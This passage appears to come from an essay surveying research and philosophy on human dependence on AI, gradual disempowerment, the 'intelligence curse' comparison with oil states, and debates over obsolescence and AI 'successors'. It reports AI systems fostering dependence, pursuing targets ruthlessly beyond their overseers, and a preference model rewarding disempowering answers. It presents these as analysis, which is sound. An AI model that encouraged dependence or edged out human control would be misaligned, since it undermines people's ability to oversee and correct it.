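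Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among programmers. They gave 52 people up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower, a gap the paper puts at 17%, and was furthest behind on questions about finding errors. It did not finish the tasks significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent several minutes writing their questions to the AI.

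Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
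| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn. But the pattern fits the result from Turkey, where pupils who got hints learned about as much as those without AI. In both cases the harm seems to come from letting AI do the part of the work that teaches the skill. Schools and employers could help prevent that, although not always easily. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in another about a quarter did despite a stricter warning.

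Both experiments were short, and they show people failing to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had. They also used older models that people had to question through a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect the effect to be greater with coding agents, which require much less thought from the user.

### Reliance in ordinary conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to rate 1.5 million real conversations that people had with Claude over about a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were both at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked mainly for conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But moderate or severe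 cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

The researchers also graded how much each user needed the AI, from people who used it as one tool among many and functioned normally without it to people who could not get through the day without it. Conversations at the highest grade made up more than 1 in 10,000 of the total but fewer than about 1 in 300. In one group of these, people asked whether to shower or eat first, consulted the AI before almost every action, and became distressed about running out of messages. The researchers could see only single conversations, so they could not tell whether AI had made these people less able to cope or whether people who were already struggling had turned to it.

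Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risks more often than average. These ratings suggest that people may delegate decisions because they enjoy it or would rather not decide, and not only because the machines' decisions bring better results, as Kaczynski assumed. Companies use human feedback to train their models, so a company that trained its models only to please users in the short term could encourage dependence without intending to. The share of rated conversations that had moderate or severe risks appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

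### What individual cases leave open about societies

None of these studies measured what would happen if a whole profession or country had to give up AI. A society can survive much individual skill loss as long as enough people remain who can do the work and teach it. If the endoscopists at one centre lost their skill, colleagues elsewhere could retrain them. A country might also depend on AI even if its people kept their skills, because it had come to need far more work than they could do.

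Even the effect on individuals is hard to measure outside an experiment. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than on supervised exams without it. Assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap might have little to do with AI.

There is some evidence that one person's reliance on AI can affect other people. The education think tank FutureEd describes a draft study, not yet peer reviewed, that followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in Turkey in spring 2025. Sungu, one of the researchers, thinks teachers may have let AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little input, and that the quality suffered. The recent decline in junior hiring would be another example if AI turned out to be the cause. If every firm in an industry stopped hiring beginners and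 recruited experienced staff from its rivals instead, the industry would eventually run out of experienced staff.

To judge how dependent an institution is on AI, researchers would need to know how many of its staff can still do the work without it, how many people are in training, and how long it would take to restore acceptable service without AI. A hospital could find out some of this by switching off its AI system for a week, with extra doctors on call.

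### Whether AI differs from earlier tools

People have depended on tools for thousands of years, and critics have long worried about it. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king warns that writing will make people forgetful because they will stop exercising their memories. He may have been right, but few people would now give up writing to get those memories back. Calculators weakened mental arithmetic without much harm to people who had one with them. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues describe sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS, but who can still see where they are and decide where to go. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them, or to act on that judgement.

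This is a good reply to the view that dependence is bad in itself, but it works less well for a tool that takes over judgement. Someone who has forgotten long division can still notice that a restaurant bill for $4,000 must be wrong. A programmer who has never learned to find errors may have no similar way to notice that the AI's code is faulty, and Shen and Tamkin's AI group did worst at finding errors.

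In *The perfect technological storm*, Kaas (2024) argues that machines meant to replace human judgement differ in kind from all earlier tools. He thinks they can calculate but lack the ethical commitment that judgement requires. People may still let machines decide, because they trust them too much, cannot see how the machines work, and cannot tell who is responsible for the outcome. Kaas's worry rests partly on AI having poor judgement, but dependence could be deeper if its judgement were excellent, because people would then have less reason to exercise their own.

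AI would also differ from earlier tools in how many skills it could replace. The calculator took over one narrow skill and left plenty of mathematicians and engineers who understood what it was doing. If AI took over most skilled work within a few decades, many professions would stop training people at about the same time. People in one field could then no longer count on those in another to teach them or check the AI.

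The power grid is the hardest comparison for the argument, because modern societies cannot give it up, yet it has not taken control of them. One reason is that the grid also depends on people. Bainbridge quotes an earlier observation that even highly automated electricity networks need people to supervise, maintain and improve them. These people understand the system and can refuse to run it, which gives them some power over its owners, and governments can call on experts like them when writing rules. An AI system that could maintain and improve itself would not need people in this way, even if people depended on it. This would require the first premise to hold for the work of running AI as well, but companies still need people to build their data centres and supply them with electricity.

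## How people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture

Most people, like the engineers who run a power grid, have some influence because others need their work. A company treats its staff well because they might leave, and a government builds schools because educated workers pay more tax. Part of the argument's third premise is that people would lose this influence once AI did their work. Gradual disempowerment means losing it step by step as AI replaces people, without a sudden takeover.

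Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could end in catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an article from an organisation that gives careers advice, divides their case into six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems roughly serve human interests.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought.
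3. Systems that rely more on AI and less on people will serve people less well.
4. AI may win key roles partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, which could draw the systems still further from human interests.
5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to do the same.
6. People could gradually lose control of all of them, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

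People could lose influence even if AI systems follow instructions and never deceive anyone or seek power. In this scenario, the people who install the systems do well at first, which encourages their rivals to copy them.

The first claim needs the word "roughly", since economies and governments also produce wars and pollution. 80,000 Hours defends it by pointing out that humanity has become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. A sceptic could reply that people benefited even though institutions never aimed at this. But if people benefited only because institutions needed them, they have more to fear from AI that could replace them.

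### Being needed as a form of control

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice, from an implicit alignment between institutions and people, which arises because institutions rely on people to function. A country can have one without the other. For example, a dictator who holds no free elections still has to feed the soldiers and keep the doctors at work.

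| | How people steer it openly | Why it needs people anyway | How AI could end the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | Buying, investing, owning | They do the work and buy the products | AI does the work, and firms sell mostly to one another |
| **State** | Voting, petitioning, going to court | They pay taxes, fight and staff the offices | AI firms pay the taxes, and machines fight and administer |
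| **Culture** | Choosing what to watch, read and repeat | They write, perform and teach | AI produces most works and talks to people directly |

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives two reasons why powerful organisations look after ordinary people. People bring in money, as profits or taxes, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power. Silicon Valley companies gave their programmers stock options, free meals and a laundry service because they badly needed their skills. If AI could do the programming for less than a person can live on, the companies would lose that reason to look after programmers. Drago and Laine call the loss of these incentives the intelligence curse.

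People also steer the economy as customers, but most of them pay with their wages. Drago and Laine expect cafés and marketing firms to lose their market, while landlords and energy companies prosper by selling to AI firms and governments. Such an economy would still serve somebody's goals, which might be a rich owner's plan to colonise Mars or a state's desire for territory. Even jobs that people want humans to do would be at risk. Parents may prefer a human teacher, but a government that no longer expected to tax the pupils' future wages would have less reason to fund the school.

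AI could also pursue an organisation's targets too well. A human sales manager asked to increase repeat purchases might refuse to exploit customers' addictions, whereas an AI told to maximise them might do it. The directors could object, but in 80,000 Hours' scenario, a company's share price plummets when its board overrules its AI, because the AI had the better strategy.

States have needed soldiers as well as workers, and the number of soldiers they needed has affected how widely they shared power. Drago and Laine recount an argument by McInnes and colleagues that bronze weapons favoured a small warrior elite because bronze was scarce. Iron allowed rulers to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Cheap autonomous drones could reverse this, since a ruler with them would not need thousands of soldiers willing to fire on a crowd.

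Governments also need officials, who can object to an order, delay it or tell a journalist. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines a future, around 2049, in which elections continue but representatives merely approve what algorithms recommend. Governments in this scenario rush to rescue industries that visibly collapse but overlook the slow decline of people's role in the economy. The paper presents all this as inevitable, although it is a scenario rather than a finding. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that a country would endanger its security by removing AI from its armed forces, so its government might have to keep automated defences it no longer wanted.

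Culture is harder to define because it includes the stories and arguments that shape what people want. If AI shaped those wants, people could still vote and buy freely but would have much less control. *Memetic Capture* (2026) therefore argues that disempowerment starts in culture and spreads to politics, then to economic regulation. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the work it cites for this dates from 2014, which is weak support for so large a claim. AI could also help people resist by making engaging material very cheap to produce. Groups with little money could then compete with rich ones for attention, and audiences could choose the message they preferred.

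People could lose some influence before AI replaces anyone. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Kulveit paper, expect people assisted by AI to outcompete people without it before AI competes on its own. They imagine someone who values a forest but is short of time, and so asks an AI to write their public comment on plans to clear it. The comment may misstate their position. If most residents did the same, the planners would hold a full consultation and still not learn what the residents thought. Sharma and colleagues found a few users who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". But these messages were private, and the researchers describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything in their data.

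### A state that lives on AI firms

In a hypothetical country, the government collects $100 billion a year, $75 billion of it from taxes on wages and workers' spending. Twenty years later it still collects $100 billion, but those taxes bring in only $20 billion, and five AI firms pay $70 billion in equal shares.

In the early years, the finance minister can make a profit on training, because spending $1 billion on it eventually adds $4 billion to wages, and a 30% tax brings back $1.2 billion. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work that the training prepares people for, so the same programme adds only $0.5 billion to wages and brings back $0.15 billion. But every $1 billion spent on power stations for data centres adds $4 billion to the AI firms' taxable profits. A minister who cared only about revenue would close the colleges and build power stations.

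The citizens can also put less pressure on the government by refusing to work and spend. If a tenth of them had done so in the early years, the government would have lost $7.5 billion a year, but now it would lose $2 billion. A single AI firm that moved abroad would cost it $14 billion, so the firms now have much of the bargaining power that the citizens once had.

The ministers still face elections, and voters can tell them to keep the colleges open at a loss, as they already do with care for the very old. But if ministers ignored the voters, or postponed an election, the voters could do less about it than before. The case against the intelligence curse therefore depends heavily on whether elections, courts and habit can restrain a government that could manage without its citizens' work.

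### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already depend on revenue that few of their citizens help produce. The term "resource curse", which Paul Krugman traces to Richard Auty in 1993, refers to the "familiar though controversial" proposition that countries rich in natural resources tend to do worse in the long run. In *Is a Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?*, Frankel states the political part of this proposition, which is that a government that controls oil or minerals does not need to raise taxes and so does not need to foster democracy.

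Drago and Laine expect AI to put many more states in this position. They suggest that the curse is taking hold when a country's revenue starts to resemble a resource state's. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. But such a share is weak evidence by itself. By their own figures, Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third from mining. Yet Norway has one of the highest standards of living in the world, while almost three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

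Drago and Laine also quote a comparison by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 live births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) ignores this variety when it says that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, a claim that is very hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

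Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to the threat of revolt, which gives rulers a selfish reason to share. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would work against a state with advanced AI. Such a state could detect nearly every plot and defeat an uprising with drones, and a ruler who had used welfare to keep the peace could always return to repression.

Norway is the hardest case for Drago and Laine. It has saved its oil income in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. The economist Steinar Holden, whom they quote, points out that when Norway found oil it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and a critical press. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking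 the Resource Curse*, raise the possibility that the political curse exists only in certain periods, such as after the oil price rise of the 1970s, or only in certain places. They note that the United States and Canada industrialised with the help of resource revenues and stayed democratic throughout.

The institutions a country has when oil money arrives seem to matter more than the share of revenue that oil supplies. Rich democracies would already have elections and courts when AI revenue arrived, as Norway did with oil. Drago and Laine answer that few countries are as well governed as Norway, and that AI would be a stronger curse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives a government some reason to develop other industries. An oil state also needs people to run its ministries and its army, and Norway still draws about 70% of its revenue from other sources. These differences are real, but they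 weaken the comparison with Equatorial Guinea as well as with Norway. No oil state has ever been able to do without its people, so neither country shows whether democracy would survive in a state that could.

### How one loss could speed another

Kulveit and colleagues think losses in different areas may reinforce one another. Economic power shapes politics and culture, and cultural change alters how people vote and what they buy. In the imaginary country, the five AI firms might pay for election campaigns and also supply the AI assistants that most people get their news from. Voters might come to see higher taxes on AI as a threat to national prosperity. Parliament would then cut the taxes, and the colleges would close for lack of money. People would know less about how their country worked and turn to the assistants more often.

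The same connections could also work in people's favour. Workers who saw the colleges closing might elect a government that taxed the firms and paid for independent news. The argument therefore needs a reason why systems that now serve people would make one another worse instead of better. One possible reason is that AI weakens people's position in all of them at about the same time, so none remains strong enough to correct the others.

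In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examines Kulveit and colleagues' account together with one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. His main criticism is that both count only the feedback that makes things worse. They leave out conflict, organised resistance and people's capacity to notice what is happening to them, so in these accounts society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". He also expects people to react to what they believe AI will do as well as to what it does, much as bank customers who fear a failure can cause one by withdrawing their money. Serious upheaval could then come well before AI can replace most people.

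This is a strong objection to treating the decline as the normal course of events, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. A strike puts pressure on an employer only if the employer needs the strikers, so people would have to resist while institutions still depended on them. If Jedlička is right that people start to fear AI early, they might resist in time.

### From economic to existential obsolescence

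Kulveit and colleagues call the end point an existential catastrophe, a term for events that destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that people could remain numerous and prosperous in such a catastrophe. For this outcome, it requires both that people have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and that no realistic means of restoring it will ever exist again. It also warns that handing tasks to AI and coming to depend on it need not lead to this outcome.

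The argument's proposed mechanism is that institutions pay more attention to people they need. The history of iron weapons and of some oil states supports this, at least as a tendency. The further claim that votes, laws and property would fail to protect people once institutions no longer needed them is conjecture, because no society has ever been in that position.

Even if they did fail, the result might only be that a few people had all the power. In much of Drago and Laine's account, states and the owners of AI control the economy while everyone else goes without. Most people would then be economically obsolete but, as in Kaczynski's scenario of a tiny elite, humanity would not be existentially obsolete unless the owners and rulers lost control too. They might drift into the dependence Kaczynski described, one decision at a time, as they tried to keep up with their rivals. Drago and Laine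 describe a similar process in firms, which replace junior staff first and, in a few cases, eventually replace the chief executive. They say they are "at our most speculative" about this last stage.

The claim that people would lose their influence permanently requires a further conjecture. People have lost influence before, under conquerors and dictators, and have often regained it, usually because their rulers still needed them or because the rulers grew old, quarrelled or ran out of money. AI might remove some of these opportunities, but it is hard to be confident that it would remove all of them forever. It is also unclear what a lasting alternative to losing influence would look like. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* notes that people would have to keep effective control while AI was more capable than them at essentially everything, by an ever wider margin.

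### Whether people would still own the machines

One objection is that AI systems have owners. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment*, the online post that presented the Kulveit paper, points out that shareholders often have little idea what their companies are doing, yet the companies mostly act in their interests. The commenter asks when the effects described would amount to human disempowerment and not just a concentration of power. Owners and ministers would also have strong selfish reasons to keep control.

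Competition might leave people little choice but to hand control to AI. Suppose two equal firms compete, and one lets AI make every decision while the other keeps people in charge. If the first grows by 10% a year and the second by 8%, the second still has 41% of their combined size after twenty years. If the first grows by 50% a year and the second by only 10% because it has to wait for human meetings, the second ends up with about 0.2%. So the pressure to hand over control depends on how much human control slows growth, and on whether the slower firm can survive with a smaller share. In the faster firm, people may still own the shares and spend the profits. They would lose control only if they could no longer tell whether the AI was acting for them, or could no longer enforce their claim.

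Owners can lose control of what they formally own. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. His predecessors noticed that they were losing their powers, however. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. That history suggests that powerful people would see the danger and resist it, although it also shows that they can lose.

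Ownership protects everyone else less well, because many people own very little. Someone who loses their savings today can usually still earn a living. If investments were their only income, they would depend completely on courts and police to protect those investments.

### Early redistribution and legal protection

Voters could deal with this by sharing out the ownership or the proceeds of AI while they still had influence. The token-tax paper recommends doing so through a tax on the use of AI models, which it urges governments to introduce before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Norway shows that a democracy with good institutions can save a windfall for everyone. Drago and Laine fear that competition would discourage such sharing, because a country that taxed its AI firms to pay everybody an income might fall behind countries that did not. Countries could reduce the pressure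 by agreeing on a minimum tax, though each would be tempted to undercut the others.

People could also have an income but little influence. If they lived entirely on state payments, they might hesitate to oppose the government that paid them. They would be less exposed to government pressure if they owned shares outright or if a constitution protected their payments.

In a discussion of the paper reproduced at *Gradual Disempowerment*, another commenter argues that the law could protect people even from much more powerful AI. Society as a whole is already far stronger than any individual, the commenter reasons, yet most people live without constant fear of it because it maintains laws against murder and theft. Ian Turner replies that he does not understand how such mechanisms would work. His doubt is reasonable, since the police and judges who now enforce the law are humans who need the same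 protection. If AI enforced the law, people would have to trust whoever gave it instructions.

### Whether loyal AI would protect its users

Some people expect AI itself to prevent gradual disempowerment, and 80,000 Hours lists this among the reasons for not treating the problem as pressing. If AI reliably did what its users wanted, anyone, including ministers and company directors, could ask it whether a new arrangement would take away their influence. It seems unlikely that all of them would give up their power without asking for advice.

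Honest AI would help most where people lose influence because they do not understand what they are agreeing to, and less where they understand but cannot act alone. In an imaginary country whose government no longer needed workers' taxes, an honest AI could tell a worker so, but it could not give the worker bargaining power unless it also helped millions of people to organise. A government's own AI might be loyal to the government rather than to its citizens.

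Some evidence also suggests that models do not reliably protect their users' independence. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores a chatbot's possible answers during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, yet it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer more likely to disempower the user. Developers could train models directly to support independence, although users who enjoy deferring to AI might not welcome this.

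### How fast AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions will have time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, and they reject the idea that technology determines its own future. *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes them as saying that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell illustrates the stages with a new language model (invention), a legal research tool built on it (innovation), and the widespread adoption of that tool by law firms (diffusion). They say most of the recent progress in AI has been invention. In slides for a talk, Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products, since tests of a model do not show whether a product built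 on it is useful.

AI can spread faster than this suggests. At the software company described earlier, AI wrote most of the code within a year of the order to double output. But programmers are unusually quick to adopt software, while courts and hospitals have to satisfy regulators and retrain staff. Slow adoption would give voters several elections in which to act while their work still mattered.

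A slower pace would not remove the danger altogether, because gradual disempowerment does not depend on speed. If each step is small and profitable, people in a country can lose their influence over thirty years without anyone ever feeling obliged to stop. Whether the extra time helps depends on whether people can tell how much influence they have already lost.

### Measuring influence

Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking human and AI influence over the economy, culture and politics, but it is not obvious what to count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human agency as a number from 0, for none, to 1, for strong influence. It uses the number only as shorthand, and acknowledges that it does not show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. Two countries might both score 0.5, one because everybody had a modest say and the other because a small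 group decided everything that AI did not.

Narrower measures would be more useful. A government could publish the share of its revenue that depends on people's work, and compare countries with similar shares but different institutions, as Eibl and Hertog did with oil. It could also record how often officials overruled an AI recommendation, whether their decision stood, and how long the office could have kept working without the system.

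## Whether becoming obsolete would be bad

The argument's fourth premise is that the predicted loss would be bad. If obsolescence helped people, or at least didn't harm them, there would be little to blame the builders for. They might still have wronged someone, because a person can be wronged without being made worse off. A surgeon who removes a patient's tonsils without asking her has wronged her even if she is healthier afterwards. A critic can therefore object to what would happen to people, or to the fact that nobody asked them.

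"Obsolescence" can mean the loss of usefulness, income, power or existence, and people can lose some of these without losing the others. A woman who looks after her disabled brother is useful but earns nothing for it. A retired engineer with a good pension has an income although no employer needs him. An engineer in a dictatorship may be useful and well paid but have almost no power.

Losing a wage is bad mainly because most people have no other way to get what they need. If a government replaced someone's wages in full for life, they would be no poorer, though they would depend on its goodwill. By contrast, many people seem to value power partly for its own sake, since they would object to having no say in the rules they lived under even if a ruler gave them everything they would have voted for. People who don't value power in this way still have reason to want it, because the next ruler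 might be less generous. No institution could make up for an early death, because dying takes away everything else a person has. But humanity could also die out without anyone dying early, if people stopped having children, and it is less obvious whom that would harm.

The value of being useful is harder to judge. Many people take pride in being needed, and a redundancy payment does not restore that pride. Danaher thinks they feel it largely because of the societies they grew up in.

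### Danaher's case for welcoming obsolescence

Danaher doubts that people could become obsolete at everything, partly because people value some activities, such as chess, for their own sake. He says the idea of obsolescence makes no sense for such activities. A firm that wants its accounts done may not care whether a person or a program does them, but a chess player who sent a program to play her match would miss out on the game she wanted to play.

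He then gives two reasons for welcoming a world in which people are obsolete in most other ways. The first is that other people's standards can be a burden. His extreme example is a fit young man in Nazi Germany, whose society presses him to serve its military and genocidal aims. An older or weaker man may find it easier to refuse. Less wicked societies also impose harmful standards. Most people have to work to survive, so they train for careers they may not want and show a dedication that can wear them out. Danaher quotes the 18th-century writer Marie Thérèse de Lambert, who thought that old age freed people from "the tyranny of opinion". He argues that even good standards limit people's freedom if others impose them. People whom nobody expected to be useful could choose their own ideals and be idle without guilt.

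The other reason is more practical. Automation could provide goods and services more efficiently and to more people, and Danaher thinks its main drawback is that it makes people obsolete. This is a serious drawback only in a society that regards obsolescence as a tragedy. A society that valued games, friendship and skill for their own sake could enjoy the benefits of automation while losing much less.

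Danaher tests his view on the case of Albert, who has wanted to be a surgeon since his early teens. Just as Albert finishes twenty years of training, a robot arrives that operates far better than he can. Danaher agrees that this is bad for Albert. But Albert chose from the careers his society offered, and he might have wanted something else if he had grown up where people did not treat a career as the main route to happiness. That does little to help Albert now. Nearly every ambition, including the ambition to play chess well, comes partly from the society around a person, and it still hurts to lose one. Even if later generations did not miss what they had never wanted, the people alive during the change would suffer most of the harm.

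Danaher also argues that a life of games and hobbies need not be hollow. He draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that virtues take on their meaning within particular practices. A chess player can learn courage and graciousness at the board, so a life spent on such practices can be good even if it adds nothing to the economy. But MacIntyre also thought that a practice has to make sense within a person's life story and fit the moral tradition of their community. Someone who believes that only paid work gives life value is unlikely to flourish at a chess club, so Danaher wants to change the culture as well as give people more free time.

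His answer is weaker for people who want to help others. If Albert became a surgeon so that patients would live, he has some reason to be glad about the robot. But he has still lost the chance to save them himself, and a tournament cannot replace that.

### Sparrow's case against

*Enhancement and Obsolescence*, by the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), imagines people who improve their bodies and brains with technology that goes out of date as quickly as a phone. His *Yesterday's Child* (2019) applies the idea to gene editing, where the problem is worse because nobody can update the genes they received as an embryo. *Could Genetic Enhancement Really Lead to Obsolescence?* (Zuk, Kostick and Lázaro-Muñoz 2019) notes that Sparrow assumes only for the sake of argument that such enhancements would improve rapidly and continuously. Sparrow thinks people might accept being overtaken if they could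 stay competitive for three or four decades, since each generation already gives way to the next.

Danaher identifies five harms in Sparrow's work. Applying them to AI requires a further step, because people would be falling behind machines instead of one another.

| Harm | What Sparrow expects from enhancement | Whether AI would do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher competition | People peak for two or three years in their early 20s, then lose out to younger rivals | Yes, if many people compete for a few remaining jobs |
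| Regret and envy | People wish they had waited for a better enhancement, and envy those who did | Partly: people may regret their choice of profession, but need not envy a machine's status |
| Long obsolescence | People with very long lives spend most of them obsolete, and children resent being born too soon | Partly: AI may learn a job before the children training for it grow up |
| Spoiled enjoyment | Even a skill people value for itself gives less pleasure beside someone far better | Sometimes, though chess has survived |
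| No easy escape | People seek enhancement because they think their present selves inadequate | Less so: a firm can buy AI without wanting better people |

Sparrow also describes a harm that has more to do with dependence. Someone whose brain implant connects them to the internet might never learn to read. If the manufacturer went out of business and the implant stopped working, that person would be worse off than someone who had never had one.

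Danaher thinks AI is a far more credible cause of obsolescence than enhancement, and that it would damage people's self-respect less. He compares a factory that closes because its product is out of date with one that fires half its workers for poor performance. Both events are tragic for the workers, but those in the closed factory have grounds for solidarity, whereas the firings would cause resentment. But AI may not closely resemble the closed factory, because it would probably replace some people long before others, as it may already be doing with beginners. Those who kept their jobs might look down on those who had lost theirs.

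In *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, Danaher replies more generally that obsolescence is a crisis only for people who value a life by what it produces. Sparrow assumes that societies would keep this outlook as more people became obsolete. Danaher sees no reason to assume this, and thinks widespread obsolescence would be a good reason to abandon that outlook.

Sparrow's most philosophical worry is that people would become like products. The Kantian tradition distinguishes people, who choose their own ends, from things, whose ends are chosen by people. Only things that people make or use can become obsolete, so a child with last year's genetic enhancements would be uncomfortably like last year's phone. Danaher replies that enhancement need not aim at usefulness, since people could try to improve their capacity for play instead.

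AI raises this worry less directly, because it makes people's skills obsolete, not their genes. Sparrow says that people can update their skills by retraining, that skills tend to belong to one area of life, and that people see their skills as less a part of who they are than their genes. But if AI outperformed someone in nearly every kind of work, retraining would not help, and they would have few other marketable skills to fall back on.

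### Achievement at work

Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go, lost 4–1 to the computer program AlphaGo in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, saying that he could not be at the top even if he became the best human player. His despair is a reason not to rely too heavily on the example of chess, because people can keep playing a game after machines surpass them but may not enjoy it as much as before.

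Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that automation reduces opportunities for achievement at work in a similar way. On their account, an achievement is greater if the result is valuable, if the person produced it through more than luck, if it took them effort or time, and if they pursued it voluntarily. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm may walk as far as before, but no longer has to work out where to go. Even people who direct AI may lose some of the achievement. AlphaGo's designers, for example, built a champion Go program but did not find its winning moves themselves.

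A reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, shares the general concern about meaningful work but finds conceptual ambiguities in the claim about achievement. People can easily confuse a loss of achievement in one job with a loss overall. A programmer who no longer writes routine code might build something she could not have built alone, and people can achieve things outside work. Achievement is also only one value among several. If AI cured a cancer that a researcher had spent her life studying, few people would wish that patients had waited for her to find the cure herself.

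In a separate article, *AI won't steal your job, just make it meaningless*, Danaher expects new technology to make work worse instead of making people redundant on a mass scale. If so, most people would not get the freedom that his defence of obsolescence promises. They would still have to work for the money, in jobs that had lost much of what made them satisfying.

### Losing power as well as usefulness

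Danaher qualifies his example of Nazi Germany by saying that being useless to a bad society can be an advantage only if that society "treats its obsolete members humanely" and leaves them alone. He admits that this could be a big "if". The Nazi regime murdered disabled people in large numbers, partly because it regarded them as a useless expense. Being seen as useless did not make them free, because they had no power to stop the regime.

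If the argument's third premise is true, people in general would lose the means of enforcing Danaher's condition. A life of chess and music still requires a home, food and somewhere to play. If a government could ignore its citizens, they would have these things only for as long as it chose to provide them. They would no longer have to impress an employer, but they might still depend on the good opinion of whoever paid their income.

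Retired people are probably the best real example of what Danaher has in mind. They show that people can live well without being economically useful. Many have stopped doing paid work without losing respect, and can spend years on a garden or their grandchildren. But they also vote, many own property, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to grow old themselves, so their example doesn't show that people can live well without power.

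Sparrow doubts that those who gain from new technology will share the benefits voluntarily. He observes that wealthy Californians live about twice as long as poor people in sub-Saharan Africa, and that Californians don't care enough to do much about it. Rich countries do support many of their own citizens who cannot work, which gives some grounds for hope, but those citizens and their relatives can vote there, unlike poor people in other countries and their relatives.

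Danaher is aware of the problem. He mentions the Marxist idea of "surplus populations", people whom capitalist production no longer needs. He recalls his earlier argument that automation could turn people into passive recipients of technology's benefits who no longer shape the world, which would be devastating for a culture that prizes human agency. His case for welcoming obsolescence is persuasive about the loss of usefulness, and about the loss of income if people have a secure replacement for it. But it offers no comparable reason to welcome the loss of power, and it depends on people keeping enough power to insist on decent treatment. A builder using this case as a defence would have to explain how people would keep that power.

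### The case for superior successors

Some people would accept humanity losing power, or even ceasing to exist, if something better replaced it. Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children". Daniel Faggella, founder of the research firm Emerj, uses the phrase "worthy successor", and TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* describes his idea. Richard Sutton was a guest on Faggella's podcast, in an episode that Faggella titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. Sutton won a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and helped develop reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error.

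The case for AI successors is most persuasive if it starts from what makes human lives valuable. People love one another, make music and try to understand the universe. If these are the things that matter, it should make no difference whether a brain or a computer does them, and superior minds might do them better and for far longer. People already accept that they will die and that their descendants will have different values, and most would be proud of descendants who were wiser and kinder than themselves. This reasoning supports handing the future only to worthy successors, not to whichever AI happens to come first.

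Sutton also tells a history of the universe in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, and some planets gave rise to life. Living things reproduce without understanding how they work, he says, but people are now designing minds that could understand and redesign themselves. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified by them. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he recommends meeting the change with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

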